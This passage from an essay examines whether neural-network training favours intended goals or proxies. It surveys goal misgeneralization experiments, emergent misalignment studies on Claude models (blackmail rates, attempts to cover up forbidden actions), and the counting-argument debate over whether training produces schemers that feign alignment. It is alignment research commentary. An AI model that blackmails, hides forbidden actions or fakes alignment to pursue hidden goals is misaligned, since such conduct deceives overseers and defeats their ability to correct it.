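| Avoiding the bad action in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
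| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice also improved the model's score in a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

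In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the prior. Before fine-tuning a base model, they trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that text resembling pretraining data can affect how a model acts after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about how many weight settings produce each behaviour, because the documents also teach the model facts about what Claude is supposed to do.

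The results are also hard to explain with the simplest frequency account. Bad behaviour in one area spread widely, while training on good behaviour in one kind of dilemma had only a small effect even on similar dilemmas. If broad traits always had a higher prior than narrow rules, both kinds of behaviour should have spread. Perhaps pretraining makes malicious characters common and scrupulous AI agents rare, but this explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers measure those frequencies separately.

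### How reliable is this generalisation?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

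The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that only some methods carry over, and they did not claim to have solved the problem. They tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models and could not rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

Better generalisation seems possible when researchers can measure a failure and try many remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These were the best of many attempts on failures with public benchmarks, so they are weak evidence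 of how well a typical method generalises.

### Other explanations for the spread

A model might also misbehave more on questions that resemble its training data, without acquiring a general character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 822 questions from real users. For each question, they compared the original model's internal activity with its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were.

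Fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to questions further from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer of each network.

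Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same task as the training examples, such as giving advice, than to prompts with the same topic, such as medicine.

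The models' internal activity provides further evidence against a single malicious character. Researchers can extract a "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity associated with bad answers, and remove it to make a model behave better. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse.

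These findings are evidence against one broad trait that spreads evenly, but pretraining could still matter. The distances come from the model before the harmful fine-tuning, so they depend on what it had already learned. A preference for behaviour near the training data would also resemble the transition bound, in which similarity can matter as much as simplicity.

Fine-tuning may also cause broad misalignment through forgetting, by weakening a model's earlier safety training and letting older behavior return. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most votes still caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most unpopular ones. The misalignment from popular answers is easier to explain by forgetting than by a malicious character.

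However, forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, and the training data must also add something to the pretrained model's behavior. On two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of misaligned models had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, and the scores usually differed significantly.

Some results may also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. After a correction for length, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A fast reversal is therefore poor evidence of a strong prior unless the good and bad examples are alike in other respects.

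### Two meanings of "prior"

Kutasov and colleagues use "pretraining prior" to mean the behaviour a model tends to fall back on when safety training does not cover a situation. In the frequency argument, a behaviour's prior is the share of weight settings that produce it, here counting only settings near the pretrained ones. The two can differ, since a model might never give a malicious answer, yet a small change to its weights might make it do so often.

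The experiments above measure how models behave after training, their internal activity, and how easily they learn. They don't count the nearby weight settings that produce a broad trait or a narrow rule, so the frequency account is an interpretation of the results.

For a more direct test, researchers could make many small random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keep those that fit the fine-tuning examples, and compare how many produce the broad behaviour with how many produce the narrow one. Random changes would rarely fit the examples, so researchers would probably need volume estimates like those of Scherlis and Belrose.

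### Why starting frequency matters in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does, so it is initially less likely to reinforce rare behaviours. A sample of 10,000 outputs will almost certainly include a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs, but has only about a 1% chance of including one that appears once in a million.

Even after a behaviour appears, its rarity slows its growth. Suppose each behaviour has its own adjustable score, and training follows the average gradient of the reward. While a behaviour's probability p is small and other outputs receive no reward, p grows at a rate proportional to p²r, where r is the behaviour's reward. One factor of p is there because a rare behaviour is rarely rewarded, and the other because raising an unlikely behaviour's score adds little to its probability.

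The time a behaviour needs to become common is then roughly proportional to 1/(p₀r), where p₀ is its starting probability and r is its reward. A behaviour that starts at 10⁻⁶ with a reward of 2 would take about 500 times as long as one that starts at 10⁻³ with a reward of 1. The behaviour that starts out more common takes over first, much as in the arrival of the frequent. In a real network, behaviours share weights, so rewarding one can make another more or less likely before the other has appeared.

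Kutasov and colleagues compared four versions of a small Claude model before and after reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. This fits the idea that the starting point matters, but the experiment did not vary how often one behaviour occurred while holding everything else fixed.

A related experiment shows that training can misalign a model even when the responses it trains on look harmless. Askin and colleagues had a well-behaved "student" model respond to harmless prompts, while a misaligned "teacher" scored how likely it would have been to produce each token. For one model, training the student to match these scores raised its average rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 67%. In a test with another model, they removed the student's visibly misaligned responses before each update, keeping 80% to 85%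 of the responses. The student became just as misaligned as without this filtering, so training had not simply amplified bad answers it already gave occasionally.

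## What is the phenotype, and its complexity, when the output is a goal?

We cannot say how often random weights produce a goal until we have decided when two networks have the same one. RNA researchers made a decision of this kind when they grouped folds into abstract shapes, and so did Johnston and colleagues when they sorted protein complexes into topologies. For a network there are at least five candidates:

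| Phenotype | Two networks match if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the training data | they give the same answers in training | goals that fit the training equally well look identical |
| Outputs on all inputs | they compute the same function | one irrelevant difference separates them |
| Behaviour in an environment | they bring about the same result there | the result depends on the environment |
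| Internal representation | they encode the same target | someone has to decode it |
| Ascribed reward function | the same rewards best explain their actions | many reward functions fit the same actions |

Outputs on the training data are too coarse to identify a goal, because networks with different goals can produce the same outputs on that data. The complete function is too fine a description. Two networks that both collect a coin but go round an obstacle on different sides compute different functions, although most people would say they have the same goal.

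### Counting policies in a small maze

In a maze that is a single row of seven squares, an agent starts on one of the five middle squares and can move left, right, up or down, though moving up or down only bumps it into a wall. In training the coin is always at the right end, and the agent learns to move right from every square. "Reach the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves in training, so they are a single phenotype. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the coin game mentioned earlier in the same way.

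Moving the coin to the left end creates five states that never occurred in training, one for each middle square. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. With four possible actions in each new state, 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies agree on the training data. Only one of them moves left from all five squares, and only one moves right from all five.

If we count complete policies, the two goals are therefore equally common, at one in 1,024 each. Suppose we instead start the agent on one square and group the policies by where it ends up:

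| Starting square | Reaches the coin | Reaches the right end | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the coin | 256 | 1 | 767 |
| Middle | 16 | 16 | 992 |
| Next to the right end | 1 | 256 | 767 |

From the square next to the right end, only the action on that square has to be "right", and the other four actions can be anything. So among the same 1,024 policies, "go right" can be 256 times as common as "reach the coin" or 256 times as rare.

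These counts treat all policies as equally likely, but random network weights would not produce every policy equally often. A network that always moves right can ignore its input, so random weights probably produce that policy much more often than most others. We would find a goal's frequency in weight space by adding up the probabilities of the policies in its group.

Goals can also be broad or narrow. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it within a certain number of minutes. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each added condition splits a goal into rarer ones, so comparing a broad goal with a narrow one partly measures how precisely someone has described them.

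### Many rewards, one policy

Knowing what an agent does in every state would not be enough to identify its goal. Researchers usually write a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

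Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling the rewards does not change which outcomes an agent prefers. Better tests can remove some of the rest. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who can watch a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment can rule out most of the remaining alternatives. Moving the coin to the left end is a small test of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the harder case of an agent that may make mistakes. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The planner includes any biases. Suppose our agent moves right from every square wherever the coin is. All these pairs explain it:

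| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| seeks the best long-run result | the right end is good |
| seeks the worst long-run result | the right end is bad |
| takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 otherwise |
| takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving right, 0 otherwise |
| moves right whatever the rewards are | everything is worth 0 |

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, for two reasons:

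1. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's own. But anyone who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write a trivial pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards. The trivial pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any pair can be.
2. The pair that we would consider correct for a human has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. All this detail probably makes the correct pair longer than the trivial ones.

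The second reason is much weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. If a brain or a network works by planning towards a goal, a complicated pair that describes this planning may be the shortest way to produce its complicated policy. The trivial pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the policy and a few extra lines. Even ten extra bits would make a pair about a thousand times less probable under a prior that halves with each bit.

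The argument may also prove too much. We could describe the universe with initial conditions that list everything that will happen and laws that do nothing, yet physicists find simplicity useful for choosing between theories.

Neither reply solves the problem of reversed signs. A planner that minimizes reward, paired with the original rewards multiplied by −1, gives the same policy as the original pair and is about as simple. So we can't use simplicity alone to determine whether the agent likes the right end or hates it.

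All five pairs in the table predict the same action in every state, so they are one phenotype if we group by behaviour. The differences between them matter to someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences, or if later training improves the planner but leaves the rewards alone. The coin example raises a separate problem, because the observer has not seen the agent in the states that matter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on predicting behaviour in such states, even for agents guided by a model of the world.

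An agent's internal workings may provide the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his is better. In the first case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the second she estimates it from his confident manner and calls if it is below half. These two algorithms produce the same action. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the quantities inside Alice's head represent, and the same is true of the numbers inside a network.

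### Which goals are simple?

The complexity of a goal depends on the measure used, even more than the complexity of an RNA shape does. Suppose each door in a maze carries a photograph and a chess position written in code. One network goes through the door whose photograph shows a cat, and another goes through the door whose chess position is a forced win for White.

For illustration, let a cat recogniser take 8 million bits to write down and 10 million steps to run. A program that knows the rules of chess and tries every continuation might take only 20,000 bits, but 10⁴⁵ steps. Four kinds of measure then disagree about which goal is simpler:

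- Program length is the Kolmogorov complexity, or its estimate.
- Measures of running time penalise slow programs. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss one that adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, and another that adds the number of steps itself.
- Circuit size is the number of parts needed to lay out the whole calculation without loops. A short program can repeat an instruction, but a network that processes its input in one pass needs separate parts for each repetition, unless there is a shortcut.
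- Length in learned concepts is the extra information needed by someone who already has the network's concepts. It is a form of the conditional complexity used earlier for mutations.

| Measure | Cat door | Chess door | Simpler goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 8,000,000 | 20,000 | chess |
| Length + log₂(steps) | about 8,000,000 | about 20,150 | chess |
| Length + steps | 18,000,000 | about 10⁴⁵ | cat |
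| Circuit size | millions of parts | astronomical, without a shortcut | cat |
| Length in the concepts of a network trained on photographs | a few bits | about 20,000 | cat |

Program length is a poor guide here, because no real network could carry out 10⁴⁵ steps. For a pretrained network, the most relevant measure seems to be the length of the goal's description in concepts the network has already learned, because the starting point strongly affects fine-tuning. But researchers would have to establish which concepts the network has before they see which goal it learns, because otherwise they could call any goal simple after the fact.

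A goal with a short description may require a complicated function. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its goal of winning is easy to state, but a mechanical description of its network is mostly a huge list of weights. For a thermostat, the goal "keep the room near this temperature" and the mechanism "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally short. The simplicity-bias ceiling applies to the function a network computes, so a goal stated in three words may still be very rare among random networks.

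### Does the network have a goal at all?

Some networks may merely react to their inputs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) proposes a grading scheme that gives the lowest score for purpose to systems with no representation of a goal. Most formal measures instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system does.

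Orseau and colleagues used this idea to distinguish "agents", which pursue a goal, from "devices", which react to their surroundings. In their test, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of reactions. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, "agent" was about 940 times as probable as "device". When it ran in circles for 25 steps, "device" was nearly 300 million times as probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

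*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's choices. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives the mouse's actual move an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it.

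The score depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. If a goal can refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the goal of taking exactly those actions predicts the policy perfectly. The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one used in training. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the optimal policy still went to the nearest target squares, so its goal appeared to be those squares alone.

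The measure closest to a phenotype frequency comes from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare two ways of drawing a policy π at random:

G(π) = P(π | draw a reward function, then a near-optimal policy for it) / P(π | draw a policy directly)

In the seven-square maze, drawing a policy for the five new states directly gives "always right" once in 1,024 tries. If random reward functions gave it once in 50, G would be about 20. To estimate G in larger cases, Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies drawn directly and policies produced by random reward functions. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from a reward function, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. They also try reward functions that are zero almost everywhere, as a stand-in for simple goals.

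But G counts reward functions, not weight settings. A policy could be optimal for many rewards and still be hard for a network to compute. Drawing the comparison policies from networks with random weights would show whether the parameter-function map itself favours goal-directed policies.

Other definitions use more than a single record of behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as consistent beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes changes made before an agent settles on a policy, when it can still adapt to them, from changes made afterwards. For a network, this suggests moving the coin, retraining the network and checking whether the policy changes.

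In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained a small network to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. An experimenter who looked only at behaviour might have mistaken a poor map for the lack of a goal.

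Some of those moves would fit the decoded map by chance, since there are only four to choose from. Altering the activity in a single layer at the decoded positions did not change the model's moves, so the model may not be using the map in its decoded form. In grids with a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. It would be hard to decide whether such a model has the goal "reach the exit" or "reach the exit, and collect keys on the way".

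| Measure | What an experimenter could count | What has to be chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | networks that a goal explains better than reactions do | the possible goals and reactions |
| MacDermott and colleagues | networks that score highly for each goal | what a goal may refer to |
| Xu and Rivera | random reward functions that lead to a given policy | how to draw the reward functions |
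| *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* | networks with a consistent reading as beliefs and a goal | the problem they are supposed to solve |
| *Discovering Agents* | training runs that adapt when actions have new consequences | which consequences to change |
| Arghal and colleagues | wrong moves that make sense on the network's own map | a method of decoding the map |

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from choices like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that nearly any system with inputs and outputs can count as goal-directed relative to some arbitrary reference point. These arguments are a good reason to fix the grouping before counting and to check whether the result holds under a different grouping. The case for not counting at all is weaker, because the frequencies of RNA shapes also depend on a chosen level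 of detail and still predict what occurs in nature.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals directly from weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier to identify which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They suggest that a goal can take so many forms inside a network that it leaves no recognisable pattern in the weights, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. This variety does not by itself rule out a frequency argument, because RNA researchers can find a sequence's shape by folding it, without needing a pattern shared by all sequences with that shape.

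## What does the bias imply about the goals that training finds?

Once we have chosen a way to group networks by goal, phenotype bias gives us an argument about which goal a network will learn:

1. Several goals fit the training signal about equally well. The coin game is a clear case, and experimenters have built others.
2. Far more weight settings produce some of these goals than others. Small networks show a bias of this kind for whole functions, but nobody has measured it for goals.
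3. Training tends to find the goals that many weight settings produce. Tests on small image tasks partly support this for functions. There are no comparable tests for reinforcement learning or large language models.
4. Training may therefore find a common goal instead of the intended one. Agents have learned unintended goals in experiments, but those experiments did not measure how common each goal was among random weights.

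These steps don't imply that the intended goal is rare. If it is the most common of the goals that fit, then by the same reasoning we should expect training to find it.

### Experiments with several fitting goals

In the coin game, agents learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in later tests.

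A proxy, meaning a goal that goes along with the intended one in training, can also persist despite some contrary evidence. An agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though they could no longer predict exactly where the cheese was from location alone. We would expect this if training trades some accuracy for simplicity, as in the free-energy formula, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

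In another maze, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gave the agent more frequent signs of progress. If so, training may have produced the goal of collecting keys because it was quick to learn, rather than because more weight settings produce it.

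One training run can produce two proxies. The agents in the coin game had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Apparently the actor had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to predict reward for getting to the wall.

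### Colour, shape and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a smaller maze with over 1,000 agents. Within each group, the agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes for each pair of objects. The table describes groups of 100 agents, all trained to find a yellow line.

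| Choice in the test | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| red line or yellow gem | textured | most strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| green line or yellow gem | textured | many preferred the line, others the gem |
| red line or green line | black | roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |

This is partly because of how computers store colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for red, green or both. An agent that looks for red has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that looks for green can see both objects and may choose the line. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something besides colour also mattered.

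Under the frequency account, an even split means that neither way of finding the line is much more common than the other, since a large difference would have given nearly all the agents the same preference. "Colour or shape" was also a poor description of the alternatives, because many agents had learned something closer to "find red" or "find green".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to find a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A preference that appears once in 10,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in 512. Developers cannot feasibly train a frontier model hundreds of times, so they could mistake a rare result for the normal one.

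### Simple shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers wanted the network to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention image classifiers that relied on snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, or on a ruler in the photograph to classify a skin lesion as malignant.

These networks may use shortcuts because the shortcuts predict the answer well. A better test of simplicity makes several features equally predictive. In 2021, Luca Scimeca and co-workers used pictures in which features such as colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. The networks preferred some features, including colour, and solutions that used those features filled much more of weight space than solutions that used the others. Scimeca's team attributed this to the preferred features' lower descriptional complexity. This is good evidence that training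 favours the same shortcuts that fill more of weight space, at least for image labels.

In the 2026 grid experiments described earlier, the language model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key, much like the agent that collected too many keys. But pretraining may explain this, because training on text about keys and doors could lead a model to treat keys as useful.

### The case that training favours schemers

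Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, is when a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. It is harder to detect than the failures above. Moving the coin is enough to reveal an agent that runs past it, but a good enough schemer would behave well in every test it recognised as a test.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, therefore assumes that training already includes enough varied situations to rule out proxies like "go right". The remaining models all understand what their designers want and differ in why they do it:

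- A model with the intended goal built in wants exactly what its designers want.
- A model with a pointer wants whatever some source in the world specifies, such as a person's instructions.
- A schemer wants something else and behaves well in order to get it later.

Hubinger divides each model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three models need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how many bits the goal takes to specify. The built-in goal has to describe everything the designers want, and the pointer has to pick out exactly the right source. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Schemers are therefore more numerous and potentially simpler, and their advantage grows as the designers' wishes become more complicated.

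The schemer is slower, because it has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage is enough to prevent scheming, because larger networks, which can do more computation, tend to generalise better.

Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case where the path of training matters more than simplicity. A network might first learn rough proxies and later learn how its training works. Extending those proxies into long-term goals would then be a small change that immediately improves its performance, since the network would have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Like the arrival of the frequent, this argument depends on what training can reach first. It also requires a network that can already plan far ahead and knows it is in training.

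### Adding up a whole class of goals

To compare one intended goal with a whole class of alternatives, we need the weight of each goal and the number of goals. If each goal has the highest probability that the simplicity-bias ceiling allows, with a = 1 and b = 0, then a goal of complexity K has weight 2⁻ᴷ.

| Goals | Complexity of each | Number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended goal | 20 | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ |
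| smaller class of alternatives | 40 | 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) | 2⁻²⁵ |
| larger class of alternatives | 40 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2⁻¹⁵ |

In both cases, the intended goal is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as any single alternative, so a class of 2²⁰ alternatives would be as likely as the intended goal. The intended goal is 32 times as likely as the smaller class but only 1/32 as likely as the larger one. Simplicity bias therefore does not guarantee that training finds the simplest goal.

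The result depends heavily on the slope. If a is ½, the intended goal has weight 2⁻¹⁰ and each alternative has weight 2⁻²⁰, so about a thousand alternatives together match the intended goal. Even the smaller class is then 32 times as likely as the intended goal. These weights are also only upper bounds, and the true weights could be much further below them for some goals than for others.

Hubinger estimates the weight of a class from its simplest member alone. In this example, that would give both classes of alternatives a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, which is too low by a factor of 2²⁵ for the larger one. The estimate works better when a class includes some goals that are much simpler than the rest. If the number of goals grows by half with each additional bit of complexity, the class has only four times the weight of its simplest member. If the number doubles with each bit, every level of complexity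 adds the same weight, and the simplest member may be a small part of the total.

Dividing the 40 bits into fixed and free ones, like the digits in the stop-signal map, gives the same result. A class of 2²⁵ goals leaves 25 bits free and fixes 15, fewer than the 20 bits the intended goal needs. A schemer's final goal would be mostly free, because the schemer behaves well in training whatever that goal is. But the ability to plan the deception requires fixed bits. If it takes 30 bits that an honest model does not need, schemers are a thousand times less likely than a model with the intended goal, however many final goals they could have.

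### Does the same argument predict that networks never generalise?

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming describes a "strict" counting argument. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme and so earn high reward, while a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any answer to the other pairs, so nearly all such functions get almost every new sum wrong. Yet the trained network generalised. Researchers have also deliberately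 trained networks that fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, which shows that networks can learn bad solutions.

The mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know no reason to prefer one. The arguments in this exchange do not all count the same things:

| Argument | What it counts | Weight of each |
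|---|---|---|
| strict counting argument | goals that earn high reward | equal |
| Hubinger's simplicity argument | models, by the bits needed to specify their goal | halves with each bit |
| Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting | functions that fit the examples | equal |
| Hubinger's reply | programs or weight settings | probability of drawing it at random |

Hubinger replied that counting functions is wrong, but that the argument was never meant to count them. A straight line through some data points is one function, but a huge number of programs compute it, since anyone can add useless instructions to a short program. Counting programs or weight settings therefore predicts that networks generalise, by the same reasoning as in the coding theorem.

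This reply keeps counting as a method, but once we count weight settings, it is no longer obvious that schemers outnumber honest models. Belrose pointed out that the claim is empirical and could easily be false, and Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the weight space of networks well enough to do the count.

Carlsmith had relied mainly on a "hazy" version of the argument rather than the strict one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until we know more about what training favours. Belrose and Pope think this has the same flaw. Carlsmith answered with the example of a man who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Learning that he recently played golf, although the town has more cinemas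 than golf courses, tells us little about where he eats.

The example works only if we know nothing about his tastes. We do know that many networks favour simple functions, so a raw count of goals is a poor place to start. But rejecting the count does not show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope also need evidence that training disfavours it.

### Random goals and random weights

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem of choosing what to count with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is

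- 1/3 if we choose its two end points at random on the circle
- 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle
- 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

The phrase "random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. "Random weights" is less ambiguous, because engineers choose a specific distribution for the starting weights. Bertrand's paradox is therefore a stronger objection to counting goals than to counting weight settings.

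In the comments on the post, a reader argued that only a tiny fraction of the weight settings that give an enormous network superhuman intelligence would also make it friendly to humans. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting possible settings is some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how training works.

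The reply gives a good reason not to treat the reader's fraction as a prediction. Selection produces legs because they are useful at many stages. The comparison is reassuring only if training rewards friendliness itself, not just behaviour that looks friendly during training.

### Is scheming simple?

Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that schemers are more likely because their goals are simpler. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. They also doubt the assumption in Hubinger's comparison that networks contain a separate part that holds a goal. They put the probability that future AI systems spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1%.

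They compare the simplicity argument with another absurd one, that a simplicity bias should favour memorisation. A network that has memorised its training data could give the same answer to every new input, which seems simpler than giving the right answers. Carlsmith replied that such a network's complete function is not simple, because it has to include all the memorised answers as well as the constant one.

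Much of this disagreement arises because people are measuring the complexity of different things. "Get as many gold coins as possible, eventually" is a short goal, and a schemer pursues it both during and after training. But the function from the schemer's inputs to its actions is complicated, because the schemer has to behave well for as long as necessary and then stop behaving well. As with AlphaGo, the function isn't common just because the goal has a short description.

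The same problem affects models that are honestly trying to help, because helping people also requires complicated behaviour. A schemer and an honest model may compute nearly the same function throughout training. We need to compare how much of weight space schemers and honest models each take up in total, and neither side of the debate has estimated that.

### When simplicity bias would be reassuring

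*Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* takes a hopeful view. It applies the work of Dingle, Valle Pérez and colleagues to a future version of the voice assistant Siri. If asked to tell a story, this Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. Copying takes far fewer instructions, so a simplicity bias should favour it.

The post presents this idea as tentative and acknowledges that the length of the instructions depends on the language they are written in. A reader objected that building another agent to do a task can be simple even if that agent's behaviour is complicated. The example also shows that simple behaviour may not be what the user intended. If the user wanted a new story, copying an old one would be harmless but still a shortcut.

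The coin game offers more direct support. Many strange policies would have worked in the 2% of levels where the coin was moved, such as going right except in those levels. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the agents learned to seek the coin instead, probably because this is simpler. Simplicity bias can therefore favor the intended goal once training rules out the easiest proxy.

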